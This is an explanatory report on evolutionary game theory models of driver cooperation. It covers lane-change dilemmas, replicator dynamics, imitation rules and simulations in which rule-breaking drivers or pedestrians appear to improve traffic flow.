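# Evolutionary game theory models of cooperation among drivers, and how their payoff assumptions shape the results

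## What does it mean to say that drivers cooperate or defect?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Transport researchers have used it to model parts of traffic since the 1990s. Some divide drivers into cooperators, who give up some time, speed or space for others, and defectors, who take what they can. These researchers draw on evolutionary game theory, which biologists founded in the 1970s to explain contests between animals, to study which kind of driver becomes more common as people copy successful drivers or learn from experience. Most of the models run on simulated roads. Their results differ a good deal, and much of the difference comes from how each modeller defines and scores cooperation.

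### A lane change as a game

When a driver signals to move into the next lane, a driver coming up in that lane can ease off to leave room or speed up to close the gap. The first driver can wait for a comfortable opening or force a way in. *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section* (Kita, 1999) is an early game-theoretic treatment of this kind of encounter. Many earlier studies of merging had looked only at how the traffic already on the road affects the merging car. Kita pointed out that a car on the main road often "gives way" by moving over a lane, so each driver affects the other and a model has to treat the two decisions jointly.

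The two drivers are the players: the lane changer, and the follower who ends up behind. The options open to each are strategies. A payoff is the number that says how well a player did, given what both chose. Ji and Levinson, in *Estimating the Social Gap with A Game Theory Model of Lane Changing*, count costs instead of gains. Their formula for one driver is

cost = γ × (crash probability × crash loss) + (1 − γ) × (value of time × extra travel time),

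where γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the driver cares about safety relative to speed. Other modellers use speed alone.

If two drivers each choose between a considerate option and a pushy one, there are four possible outcomes. Game theorists have a standard letter for a driver's payoff in each.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
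| **You defect** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

If the lane changer waits for a large enough gap and the follower opens one, both get R. If the lane changer forces its way in front of a follower who was making room, the lane changer gets T and the follower, who has to brake, gets S. If the follower shuts out a lane changer who was waiting for a gap, the follower gets T and the lane changer gets S. If the lane changer forces its way in and the follower refuses to make room, both get P, which means hard braking or a collision.

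Not every such game poses a problem. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, set out the usual test. A game is a social dilemma when its payoffs meet four conditions:

1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats being the only one who cooperates.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting and being exploited.
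4. T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

The third condition makes mutual cooperation clearly the best arrangement. Without it, a driver who exploited others half the time and was exploited the other half would do at least as well as one who always cooperated with other cooperators. The fourth condition creates the conflict. Greed is the gain from defecting on someone who cooperates, and fear is the loss avoided by defecting on someone who defects.

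Which of the two is present decides the type of dilemma. The numbers below are the examples that Leibo and colleagues give.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Order of payoffs | Source of the pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | T > R > P > S | greed and fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | T > R > S > P | greed only |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | R > T > P > S | fear only |

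In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a driver does better by closing the gap whatever the other driver does. In Chicken, closing the gap is better only if the other driver will back off, because two pushy drivers get the worst outcome. In a Stag Hunt, a driver does best by matching the other, so making room is better only if the lane changer is going to merge gently. A finding that some stretch of traffic "is a dilemma" therefore does not show how hard cooperation would be to sustain there.

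Ji and Levinson also write of greed and fear, but they mean the wish to save time and the dread of a crash, which are components of the payoffs rather than comparisons between them. The textbook games are also symmetric, whereas a lane changer and the driver behind have different goals and risks, so each needs their own R, S, T and P. *Fairness over Equality* (2026), a paper on asymmetric dilemmas, requires the inequalities to hold for both players. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, apply the test to each role separately, so the same lane change can be a dilemma for the driver moving over but not for the driver behind. The second approach is less strict, so it will classify more interactions as dilemmas.

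### The road underneath the game

How much a driver gains by pushing in, and how much other drivers lose, depends on how full the road is. Traffic researchers describe this with three quantities. Density is the number of vehicles per kilometre of road at one instant. Flow is the number that pass a fixed point per unit of time. *Constructing the fundamental diagrams of traffic flow from large-scale vehicle trajectory data* (He and Wu, 2025) defines the third, average speed, as flow divided by density. Twenty cars per kilometre at an average speed of 100 km/h therefore make a flow of 2,000 cars an hour.

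A plot of traffic flow against density is called a fundamental diagram. Flow rises at first, because more cars pass a given point when density increases and speed doesn't change, and it falls once the loss of speed from crowding outweighs the added cars. Göttlich and Heieck (2026), in *Data-driven calibration of a two-dimensional traffic flow model*, drew such diagrams from recordings of German traffic. On the A43 motorway near Münster, which a drone filmed through a morning rush hour, flow rose almost in a straight line up to about 40 vehicles per kilometre, then levelled off or fell. On a single urban lane in Heidelberg with a 30 km/h limit, flow began to fall at about 20 vehicles per kilometre, and traffic hardly moved above roughly 80.

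The simplest form of the curve is a triangle. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, defines it by three parameters: the free-flow speed u, the density k<sub>j</sub> of a standing jam, and the speed w at which a disturbance travels backwards through a queue. At density k, the flow is the smaller of u × k and w × (k<sub>j</sub> − k). He and Wu put the backward speed of stop-and-go waves at 10 to 20 km/h. If u is 100 km/h, w is 15 km/h and the jam density is 133 cars per kilometre, the flow in one lane peaks at about 1,740 cars an hour, when the density is about 17 cars per kilometre.

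Real measurements scatter widely on the crowded side of the peak. Boris Kerner, who studied detector data from German motorways in the 1990s, concluded that no single curve could describe them. His three-phase theory divides traffic into free flow and two kinds of congestion, synchronized flow and wide moving jams. In practice, according to the survey *Traffic Flow Theory*, speeds are low in both, but flow stays close to that of free traffic in synchronized flow and is low in a jam. Kerner formally distinguishes them by the downstream front, where cars leave the congestion and speed up again. *Effect of Autonomous Driving on Traffic Breakdown in Mixed Traffic Flow* (2020) explains that this front keeps its average speed through bottlenecks in a wide moving jam but not in synchronized flow. The crowded but still moving states are the interesting ones for the game, because cars are close enough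 together for one driver's move to hurt others and there is still a good flow to lose.

A lane change can harm drivers far behind who never saw it, because small disturbances in traffic can grow. *Math can help reduce traffic jams* (Herzallah, 2026) describes a 2008 Japanese experiment in which 22 people drove round a circular track, trying to hold a constant speed. Within minutes, small differences in braking had grown into a stop-and-go wave, though there was no obstacle on the track.

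To study such effects researchers need a driver model, meaning the rules by which each simulated car accelerates, brakes and changes lanes. Many of them use a cellular automaton, in which the road is a row of cells and all cars move at once in discrete time steps. The standard one is the Nagel-Schreckenberg model. Its cells are 7.5 metres long, the space one car takes up in a dense jam, and each holds one car or none. *The Nagel-Schreckenberg model revisited* lists four rules for every step:

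1. Raise the speed by one cell per step, up to the maximum.
2. If the gap ahead is shorter than that, cut the speed to fit the gap.
3. With a fixed probability, cut the speed by one more.
4. Move forward.

A maximum speed of five cells per step, with steps of about one second, corresponds to 135 km/h. The third rule represents inattention and overreaction, and without it jams would not form spontaneously. *Statistical Physics of Traffic Flow* notes that swapping the second and third rules stops cars from braking more than they must, and spontaneous jams disappear. A study of whether pushy drivers cause jams would therefore reach different conclusions with the two versions, even though the drivers' manners are the same in both.

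Models of two-lane roads also need rules for changing lanes. These commonly include an incentive condition (the other lane offers something better) and a safety condition (the gap behind is long enough). A modeller can represent differences in manners by giving one group of drivers stricter conditions than another.

### Why an evolutionary treatment

Classical game theory works out what fully rational players would choose, but drivers don't fit that assumption well. Ji and Levinson observe that drivers decide when to change lanes from experience and emotion, and have no time to analyse. In *Traffic Games*, Cortés-Berrueco, Gershenson and Stephens (2016) add that drivers may lack the information to calculate a best choice, and that models with perfectly rational drivers need a lot of computing power.

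Drivers also interact with strangers. Direct reciprocity, a well-known route to cooperation in which players treat a partner as that partner last treated them, works only if the same two players are likely to meet again. Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues left it out of their simulation because two drivers have almost no chance of a second encounter except in a jam, when few people change lanes.

An evolutionary model doesn't need drivers to calculate or to know each other. Each driver has a habit that earns some payoff in traffic, and habits with higher payoffs spread. The next section derives the replicator dynamics, the basic equation for this process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* notes that "evolution" in this field can mean cultural evolution, a change in beliefs and norms over time. In a traffic model, habits spread without births or deaths, as drivers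 imitate others or repeat what worked.

Ji and Levinson doubt that the evolutionary approach suits lane changing as it stands, because the evolutionary process is long and its outcome depends heavily on particular conditions, such as the initial share of cooperators and the density of traffic. The objection about speed is stronger if the aim is to predict what a particular driver will do in the next ten seconds than if it is to explain how manners on a road settle over months or years. Sensitivity to starting conditions is a problem for either purpose.

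### Two drivers, or everyone at once

In the scene with the signalling driver, each player has one identifiable opponent. In another kind of model there are no opponents, and a driver's payoff depends on the share of cooperators on the whole road. The drivers affect one another through congestion. Tanimoto, Kukida and colleagues presented a model of this kind at a conference in 2014, in *Traffic Flow Simulation Dovetailed with Evolutionary Game Theory*. They simulated two groups of drivers on a two-lane road and measured the average speed of each group at every possible mix of the two.

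The four payoffs can then be read from two curves, which show each group's average speed as the share of cooperators rises from zero to one. R is the cooperators' speed when everybody cooperates, and P is the defectors' speed when everybody defects. T is the speed of a lone defector among cooperators, and S is the speed of a lone cooperator among defectors. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the defectors' curve lies above the cooperators' curve throughout, but traffic as a whole flows best when everybody cooperates.

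A rude merge harms the follower in the two-driver game, while in the population game the harm spreads over everyone, including the rude driver, and each defector may notice only a tiny part of it. *Social dilemma in traffic with heterogeneous drivers* (2020) compares the population game to the Tragedy of the Commons, in which people ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding one more animal.

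The models in this report concern how drivers behave on a road they already share. Route choice, in which drivers pick between roads and affect each other through congestion, is also a game, but it is a separate subject with a larger literature. *Emergence of cooperation and a fair system optimum in road networks* contrasts two outcomes of route choice. In a user equilibrium, selfish choices settle into a stable and fair pattern that wastes time overall. In a system optimum, total travel cost is as low as possible, but some drivers get a worse trip than others. A cooperator in that setting accepts the slower road.

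### The label is the modeller's choice

No law of traffic says which manoeuvre counts as cooperation. Each modeller decides, and they have decided differently.

| Work | Cooperation | Defection |
|---|---|---|
| Tanimoto and colleagues | staying in the lane one starts in | changing lanes to get ahead |
| *Social dilemma in traffic with heterogeneous drivers* | staying in line on a single-lane road | overtaking |
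| Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues | changing lanes cautiously, with strict regard for regulations | changing lanes boldly, with loose regard for them |
| Ji and Levinson | whatever benefits the two drivers taken together | whatever benefits only oneself |
| Chung and colleagues | belonging to the gentler of two groups in recorded data | belonging to the more aggressive group |

These definitions conflict. A driver who waits for a long gap and then moves over smoothly cooperates under Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues' definition but defects under Tanimoto and colleagues', which counts any lane change made to get ahead as defection. Kita's courteous driver changes lanes to help someone else. Ji and Levinson count yielding as cooperative when it lowers the joint cost, so the same act can be uncooperative under other conditions.

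Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues write that labels other than "cooperate" and "defect" would also work, but they think these are useful because many regulations are based on fair use of the road. Chung and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to split drivers into two groups by features such as how long a lane change took and how sharply the car crossed the line. They named the groups only afterwards, and they call their terms "open to interpretation".

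Leibo and colleagues note that cooperativeness in social dilemmas is usually a matter of degree and describes a whole course of behaviour. Drivers, for example, brake a little or a lot and leave gaps of every length. A two-strategy game has to divide this continuous range into cooperation and defection. Where the modeller sets the boundary changes which drivers count as cooperators, and therefore the average payoff that cooperators appear to earn.

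## How does the share of cooperative drivers change over time?

Suppose that every driver on a busy road has a fixed habit of cooperating or defecting, that x is the share who cooperate, and that drivers meet at random. A cooperator then meets another cooperator in a fraction x of encounters and earns R, and meets a defector in the rest and earns S. The average payoffs of the two groups are

f<sub>C</sub> = xR + (1 − x)S

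f<sub>D</sub> = xT + (1 − x)P.

Now let the drivers copy each other. From time to time a driver compares results with another driver picked at random. If the other earned more, the driver adopts the other's habit with a probability proportional to the difference. Such a comparison changes x only when a cooperator and a defector are paired, and the chance of that is proportional to x(1 − x). In suitable units of time, the share of cooperators therefore changes at the rate

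dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f<sub>C</sub> − f<sub>D</sub>).

This is the replicator equation for two strategies. Taylor and Jonker introduced it in 1978 for animals that breed in proportion to their payoffs. In their version, the cooperators' share grows at a rate equal to f<sub>C</sub> minus the population's average payoff, xf<sub>C</sub> + (1 − x)f<sub>D</sub>, which gives the same equation. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory: Temporal and spatial effects beyond replicator dynamics*, credit Dirk Helbing with first deriving it from imitation.

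The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when one habit is rare, since few drivers then come across it. The other factor sets the direction. Written as the defectors' advantage, it is

f<sub>D</sub> − f<sub>C</sub> = x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S),

an average of greed and fear, weighted by who is on the road. Greed matters most where nearly everyone is considerate, and fear where nearly everyone is pushy.

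### Three games worked through

In the phase lines below, the left end is a road with no cooperators and the right end is a road with only cooperators. Arrows show which way x moves. A filled circle marks a state the population returns to after a small disturbance, and an open circle marks a state it moves away from.

| Game | T | R | S | P | f<sub>C</sub> − f<sub>D</sub> | Phase line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
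| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −(1 + x) | ● ← ← ← ← ○ |
| Chicken | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 3x | ○ → ● ← ← ○ |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3x − 1 | ● ← ○ → → ● |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors earn more than cooperators at every value of x, so the share of cooperators falls to zero. When 90% of drivers cooperate, for example, cooperators average 2.7 and defectors 4.6. The population's average payoff falls from 3 to 1 as cooperation declines, because each driver who switches to defecting gains, but the others together lose more.

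In Chicken, the rarer habit pays better. Cooperators do better when fewer than a third of drivers cooperate and worse when more do, so the population settles at x = 1/3. Both groups then earn 5/3, well below the 3 that everyone would earn under full cooperation. (With these numbers 2R equals T + S, so the game just misses the third condition for a social dilemma. That makes no difference to the phase line.)

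The Stag Hunt has a tipping point at the same value. If 30% of drivers cooperate at the start, cooperation dies out, and if 40% do, it spreads to all drivers. A campaign that raised the share from 30% to 40% could then stop, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma its effect would wear off once it ended. The tipping point depends on the payoffs. In Roca and colleagues' own Stag Hunt, where R = 6, T = 5, P = 2 and S = 1, it is 50%.

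These three pictures depend on f<sub>C</sub> and f<sub>D</sub> being straight lines in x, as they are when drivers meet in random pairs. In the population game, the payoffs are the average speeds of the two groups, and f<sub>C</sub> and f<sub>D</sub> are measured curves. These curves can cross more than once, in which case the four end values R, S, T and P don't determine what happens in between.

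### Evolutionarily stable strategies

John Maynard Smith and George Price defined a test for stability before the replicator equation was introduced. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, a few newcomers with a different strategy can't spread. This holds if the established strategy does better against itself than the newcomers do against it. It also holds if both do equally well against the established strategy, but the established strategy does better against the newcomers than they do against each other.

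Cooperation is therefore evolutionarily stable if R > T, or if R = T and S > P. Defection is stable if P > S, or if P = S and T > R. Only defection is stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while both strategies are stable in the Stag Hunt. Neither is stable in Chicken, but a mixed strategy of cooperating at random one time in three is. Maynard Smith interpreted such a result as describing a population in which either a third of the drivers could always cooperate or every driver could cooperate a third of the time. The average payoffs are the same in both cases.

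### Payoffs that make no difference

The equation stays the same if the payoff for meeting a cooperator rises by a for both strategies and the payoff for meeting a defector rises by b for both. R and T then rise by a, and S and P rise by b. As a result, f<sub>C</sub> and f<sub>D</sub> both rise by xa + (1 − x)b, so the difference between them does not change. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (Requejo-Martínez, 2013) proves this for any number of strategies.

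The equation includes only greed and fear, not the other conditions for a social dilemma, which make cooperation worth having. For example, subtracting 3 from R and T in the Prisoner's Dilemma above gives T = 2, R = 0, S = 0 and P = 1. Mutual defection now beats mutual cooperation, so there is no longer a dilemma, but f<sub>C</sub> − f<sub>D</sub> is still −(1 + x) and cooperation dies out at the same speed. Similarly, if considerate driving smooths traffic for everyone, including pushy drivers, that benefit raises R and T equally and does not help considerate driving spread.

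The proof depends on cooperators and defectors meeting the same mix of opponents. Many simulations instead put each driver in a cell of a grid, where it plays only against its neighbours. For example, a cooperator might have three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour, whose other three neighbours all defect. With the original Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, the cooperator averages (3 + 3 + 3 + 0)/4 = 2.25 and the defector (5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2, so the defector has reason to copy the cooperator. The subtraction takes 3 from each encounter with a cooperator, which affects three of the cooperator's four encounters but only one of the defector's. The cooperator then averages 0 and the defector 1.25, so the cooperator has reason to copy the defector.

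Even adding the same constant to all four payoffs can change the outcome. Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009) show in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* that this happens if drivers add up their payoffs and some have more neighbours than others, because each driver then receives the constant once per neighbour. Averaging payoffs per encounter removes this effect, but not the one in the grid example.

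Ohtsuki and Nowak found a correction for networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours and payoffs have only a slight influence on who copies whom. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* gives their formula for one updating rule, in which a randomly chosen player drops its strategy and the neighbours compete to replace it. With four neighbours each, it amounts to adding

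[5(R − P) − (T − S)] / 10

to f<sub>C</sub> − f<sub>D</sub>. The benefit of mutual cooperation, R − P, now counts. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma the correction is 0.5, too little to save cooperation. Add 4 to R and T, and it becomes 2.1, enough for cooperation to take over from any starting share. In a mixed population these two games would evolve identically.

Whether cooperation spreads also depends on the updating rule. McAvoy and Hauert (2015), in *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games*, discuss a game in which a cooperator bears a cost to give the other player a benefit. With four neighbours, cooperation spreads under the rule just described if the benefit is more than four times the cost. If players imitate but may also keep their own strategy, the benefit has to be more than six times the cost.

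### How simulated drivers change their habits

In a common rule, driver X picks a neighbour Y at random and copies Y's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(E<sub>Y</sub> − E<sub>X</sub>)/K)),

where E<sub>X</sub> and E<sub>Y</sub> are the payoffs the two have earned. The name "Fermi rule" comes from statistical physics, where the same formula describes particles. K is the noise. If Y earned one unit more than X, the chance of copying is 73% at K = 1, almost 100% at K = 0.1 and about 52% at K = 10. A driver sometimes copies a neighbour who did worse, which could stand for misjudgement or for motives outside the payoffs.

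For a large mixed population, the chances that x goes up or down follow from formulas that Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, set out. Subtracting one from the other gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh((f<sub>C</sub> − f<sub>D</sub>)/2K).

The function tanh ranges from −1 to 1 and has the same sign as its argument, so the phase lines keep the same arrows and circles, but the share of cooperative drivers changes at a different speed. When K is large, the equation is close to the replicator equation slowed down by a factor of 2K. When K is small, only the sign of the payoff difference matters, so a driver copies someone who saved two seconds as readily as someone who saved ten minutes. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) therefore distinguishes the Fermi rule from other copying rules that lead to the standard replicator equation.

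K also has units, so readers can learn little from its value unless they know the scale of the payoffs. According to *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008), multiplying all payoffs by a constant strengthens selection by that factor, which here is equivalent to dividing K by the constant. In the plain replicator equation, the same multiplication would only change how fast the shares change. If a modeller sets K = 1 and measures payoffs in metres per second, an advantage of 1 m/s gives the 73% chance of copying. If the modeller switches to kilometres per hour without adjusting K, the same advantage becomes 3.6 units and gives a 97% chance.

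A driver may also copy whatever most others do. Say that each driver looks at three others and adopts the habit that at least two of them have. In a mixed population this gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1),

which has a tipping point at one half and no payoffs in it at all. Considerate driving could survive a Prisoner's Dilemma under this rule, provided that more than half of drivers were considerate to begin with. Pushy driving could equally survive in a game where it benefited nobody.

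Under individual reinforcement, drivers don't look at others. They repeat what worked for them and drop what didn't. The replicator equation doesn't describe this in general, and the outcome can be quite different. Imagine drivers in the Prisoner's Dilemma who are content with any payoff above 2 and otherwise switch. Cooperators and defectors are both content after meeting a cooperator and both switch after meeting a defector, so

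dx/dt = (1 − x)² − x(1 − x) = (1 − x)(1 − 2x).

Half of the drivers end up cooperating in a game where imitation would leave no cooperators. Cooperation can also reappear on a road where nobody cooperates, because disappointed defectors try it, whereas pure imitation can never bring it back. Some gentler reinforcement rules reproduce the replicator equation on average, but x is then the probability that one driver cooperates. In Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues' model, drivers also learn from their own lane changes, using a rule discussed in a later section.

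### How well driving fits the assumptions

The replicator equation assumes an infinitely large population whose members meet at random. A commuter motorway has enough drivers to approximate an infinite population, but simulations often don't. Chung and colleagues, for example, use a grid of 20 by 20 vehicles. In a finite population that changes only by copying, chance eventually eliminates one of the two habits, even in Chicken, where the equation predicts a stable mix. Traulsen and Hauert note that when the equation predicts such a mix, the expected time until one habit disappears grows exponentially with population size. With a few hundred drivers, the mix may therefore last longer than any practical simulation.

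The assumption that drivers meet at random is harder to defend, because traffic sorts them by lane and speed, and drivers in a slow queue have the same neighbours for minutes. Sorting favours cooperation if it makes drivers more likely to meet others of their own type. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperation takes over once sorting pairs drivers with their own type in more than half of encounters and the rest are random. Sorting by lane could instead hinder cooperation if pushy drivers seek out lanes where others leave gaps.

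Drivers may also learn from only some of the people they meet. Masuda (2013), in *Evolution via imitation among like-minded individuals*, models two groups that value the same outcomes differently and interact freely, but copy only their own members. Even a slight difference between the groups' payoffs can lead them to opposite strategies in Chicken. On a road, hurried drivers might all become pushy and unhurried ones all considerate, whereas the single equation would predict a mix of habits in each group. In Chung and colleagues' model, automated and human-driven vehicles likewise copy only their own type.

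Copying also requires that drivers can observe each other's payoffs. A driver can see a car cut in ahead, but not whether it reached its destination any sooner or nearly hit someone two kilometres on. The gains from defecting are easier to see than the losses, so real imitation could favour defection more than the equation implies. Chung and colleagues assume that all drivers know which game they are playing, because gaps and speeds are observable. That is plausible, but it is much less plausible that drivers can observe each other's payoffs.

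Finally, f<sub>C</sub> and f<sub>D</sub> are averages over many encounters, which makes sense if drivers change their habits slowly. Roca and colleagues simulated the opposite extreme, in which only one pair plays before a member of the population is replaced. Only T and S then affect the outcome, because a pair with the same strategy can only reproduce that strategy. If T is greater than S, defection takes over from almost any starting point. This happened even with R = 1, T = 0.75, S = 0.25 and P = 0.01, where cooperating is the better choice against either opponent. In Chicken, the stable mix of cooperators and defectors disappeared.

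A driver who refines a style over years of commuting is close to the slow case, and one who resolves never to let anyone in again after a single bad merge is close to the fast one. The difference matters most when defection occasionally leads to a large loss. Suppose that pushing in gains 1 unit in nine situations out of ten and loses 20 in the tenth, when someone has to brake hard. It loses 1.1 on average, so drivers who average their results give it up. Drivers who revise after every situation with little noise see a gain nine times out of ten, so pushing in spreads. Chung and colleagues' simulation is an example of the fast case, because each time step uses one recorded lane-change situation, which every vehicle plays with all its neighbours before it may change strategy.

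### Lane changers and followers

So far both drivers have had the same payoffs, which isn't true of a lane change. Let x be the share of lane changers who cooperate and y the share of followers who do, and mark the payoffs of the two roles 1 and 2. Masuda gives the standard equations for this case, which in the present notation are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[y(R<sub>1</sub> − T<sub>1</sub>) + (1 − y)(S<sub>1</sub> − P<sub>1</sub>)]

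dy/dt = y(1 − y)[x(R<sub>2</sub> − T<sub>2</sub>) + (1 − x)(S<sub>2</sub> − P<sub>2</sub>)].

Lane changers' payoffs depend on how followers behave, and vice versa. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) confirms that the invariance also holds for each role separately.

Modellers can return to a single equation by assuming that every driver is a lane changer half the time and a follower the other half, and averaging the payoffs of the two roles. Chung and colleagues do this by having each pair of neighbours play twice, swapping roles, with each vehicle using the same strategy both times. The averaging is harmless if drivers behave the same way in both roles, but someone who politely lets others in may still change lanes ruthlessly.

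When both roles have the Chicken payoffs from the table, the averaged equation predicts a stable mix in which a third of drivers cooperate. In the two-role equations, the same mix is a saddle point, which the population leaves if the share of cooperators differs even slightly between the roles. If lane changers start out a little less cooperative than followers, all lane changers end up pushing in and all followers make way. If lane changers start out more cooperative, the reverse convention develops. Either convention works like a priority rule and prevents the clashes in which both drivers get 0. A driver who spends half the time in each role then gets an average payoff of 3, compared with 5/3 in the mix. Such a rule cannot emerge in the averaged equation, which does not distinguish between the roles.

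Averaging the payoffs causes different errors with other combinations of games. If lane changers have the Stag Hunt payoffs and followers have the Chicken payoffs, the averages are R = T = 4 and S = P = 0.5, and the averaged equation predicts that the share of cooperators never changes. When the roles are kept separate, x and y cycle endlessly around one third. Averaging can also hide a dilemma. If lane changers are in the Prisoner's Dilemma above and followers gain 3 by cooperating whatever the lane changer does, the averaged game leads to universal cooperation, although every lane changer would do better by defecting.

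McAvoy and Hauert prove that averaging payoffs is valid in a related case, where payoffs depend on the players' locations, as they might between a lane drop and an open stretch of motorway. Their result holds approximately for large networks where every player has the same number of neighbours, when payoffs influence copying only weakly. It doesn't cover payoffs that depend on who the player is, and Chung and colleagues say their simulation has payoffs of this kind.

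## What happens when some drivers ignore the rules of the road?

Some modellers define cooperation as following a traffic rule. A cooperator keeps to the right or gives way as the rule requires, and a defector ignores it. The payoff is the time a driver takes, or how freely people can move. In several of these simulations, traffic unexpectedly improves as more drivers ignore the rule. Judging whether that could happen on a real road requires knowing whether the effect comes from the game, the road layout or the way drivers copy each other.

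### Keeping to one side

Two people approach each other head-on, and each steps aside to the left or the right. They pass if both choose the same side, and otherwise they collide. Baek, Minnhagen and colleagues (2009), in *Flow improvement caused by agents who ignore traffic rules*, score a pass as 1 and a collision as 0. If a share Q of the population keeps right, someone who keeps right passes a fraction Q of the people they meet, and someone who keeps left passes a fraction 1 − Q. The payoff of each convention is therefore the share of people who follow it, and the replicator equation becomes

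dQ/dt = Q(1 − Q)[Q − (1 − Q)] = Q(1 − Q)(2Q − 1).

This is the same equation as for drivers who copy the majority of three others, so the tipping point is again one half. Just above it, at Q = 1/2 + ε, ε grows at a rate of about ε/2, so even a slight majority for one side gets larger. The population ends up on one side of the road, and which side may depend on chance. This is not a social dilemma, because either convention gives the same payoff once everyone follows it.

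In Baek and colleagues' game, people who ignore the rule pick a side at random each time, so they pass half of the people they meet. If a share p of people always keep right and the rest ignore the rule, two people who keep right always pass each other, while any other pair passes half of the time. The average payoff is (1 + p²)/2, which rises until p = 1, so people who ignore the rule can only lower the average payoff in this game.

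The simulation produced a different result. Its agents are pedestrians on a strip of cells with walls at the sides. They start at random positions, and half walk in each direction. An agent steps forward if the cell ahead is free. If the cell is occupied, an agent that follows the rule tries the cell on the right first, while one that ignores the rule tries either side with equal probability. Agents never change type, so the simulation does not model evolution.

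Each run tended towards either a complete jam or a flow without collisions, and Baek and colleagues compared how often different crowds avoided the jam. Crowds of abiders did better than crowds of ignorers, as the game implies, but some mixed crowds did better still. On a strip 100 cells wide and 400 long, a crowd with 60% abiders jammed at a higher density than one with 90%. The effect was weaker on a strip half as wide and half as long.

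The cause is the random start. Abiders walking up the strip drift to one side and abiders walking down drift to the other, so they run into each other in the middle and form long, narrow, dense trains where jams start. Ignorers have no preferred side, and enough of them break up the trains and spread the crowd more evenly. Baek and colleagues rejected a simpler explanation, that abiders waste the middle of the road by crowding along the walls. In their model, abiders who never have to stop stay in the lane they have formed, and a full column moves as fast as a sparse one.

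The improvement therefore comes from geometry and starting positions. It might occur when pedestrians mingling on a crowded street all set off for home at once, the situation Baek and colleagues have in mind. Cars on a two-way road are already sorted by direction, so a rule-breaker has no such trains to break up.

### Giving way to the right

Paissan and Abramson (2013), in *Imitation dynamics in a game of traffic*, simulate cars in a town where the only rule is to give way to vehicles from the right. The town is a square grid of single-lane, one-way streets that alternate in direction. Each block between two junctions has room for one car, which advances one block per time step if the next block is empty. Cars that leave the town re-enter at a random point on its edge.

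When two cars reach a junction together, their strategies determine how many time steps each needs to cross. Paissan and Abramson treat the two longer delays as parameters and mostly set them to 3 and 100.

| Driver on the left | Driver on the right | Left driver's time | Right driver's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 2 | 1 |
| cooperates | defects | 2 | 1 |
| defects | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
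| defects | defects | 100 | 100 |

In the first two cases, the driver on the left waits for one step. In the third, both drivers try to go and lose time sorting it out. In the fourth, they crash.

With these numbers, no driver gains by breaking the rule. A driver on the left needs 2 steps when cooperating, but 3 when defecting against a cooperator and 100 when defecting against a defector. A driver on the right needs 1 step under either strategy if the other car yields, and otherwise saves 97 steps by cooperating. If each driver is on the left half of the time, cooperating against a cooperator takes 1.5 steps on average and defecting takes 2. Against a defector, the averages are 2.5 and 100. Because these payoffs create neither greed nor fear, the junction is not a social dilemma, and under the replicator equation all drivers would end up obeying the rule. Defecting would become tempting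 only if a driver on the left could push through in fewer than the 2 steps it takes to wait.

Paissan and Abramson first ran the model with fixed strategies. Cooperators were faster than defectors at every density, whether they made up 25% or 75% of drivers. At intermediate densities, defectors moved faster in the town with 75% cooperators than in the town with 25%, because they met fewer drivers who would crash into them. Each of those defectors would have been faster still by obeying the rule, although Paissan and Abramson describe them as exploiting a cooperative population.

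### Imitation that ignores payoffs

In a second set of runs, drivers copied each other. At long intervals, each driver counted the cooperators and defectors met since the last count. A cooperator then switched with a probability equal to the share of defectors in that count, and a defector switched with a probability equal to the share of cooperators. Paissan and Abramson call this imitating the majority, though a driver can also copy a minority. The time drivers lost did not affect their decisions. The population settled at 56% cooperators from any starting mix, even a single cooperator, unless a very small group died out by chance.

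If drivers could recognise every strategy they met, this rule would have no direction. With a share x of cooperators, a fraction x(1 − x) of all drivers would switch each way. But a cooperator who gives way can't tell whether the driver on the right would have respected the rule, and counts the encounter as half a cooperator and half a defector. Paissan and Abramson approximate the effect by letting cooperators switch with probability 1/2 and defectors with probability x, which gives

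dx/dt = x(1 − x) − x/2 = x(1/2 − x).

The only stable point is at one half. The approximation shows why rule-breaking survives in a game that rewards obedience. Drivers copy what they believe others are doing, and those who give way overestimate the number of defectors whenever defectors are in the minority. The approximation doesn't explain the difference between 50% and 56%.

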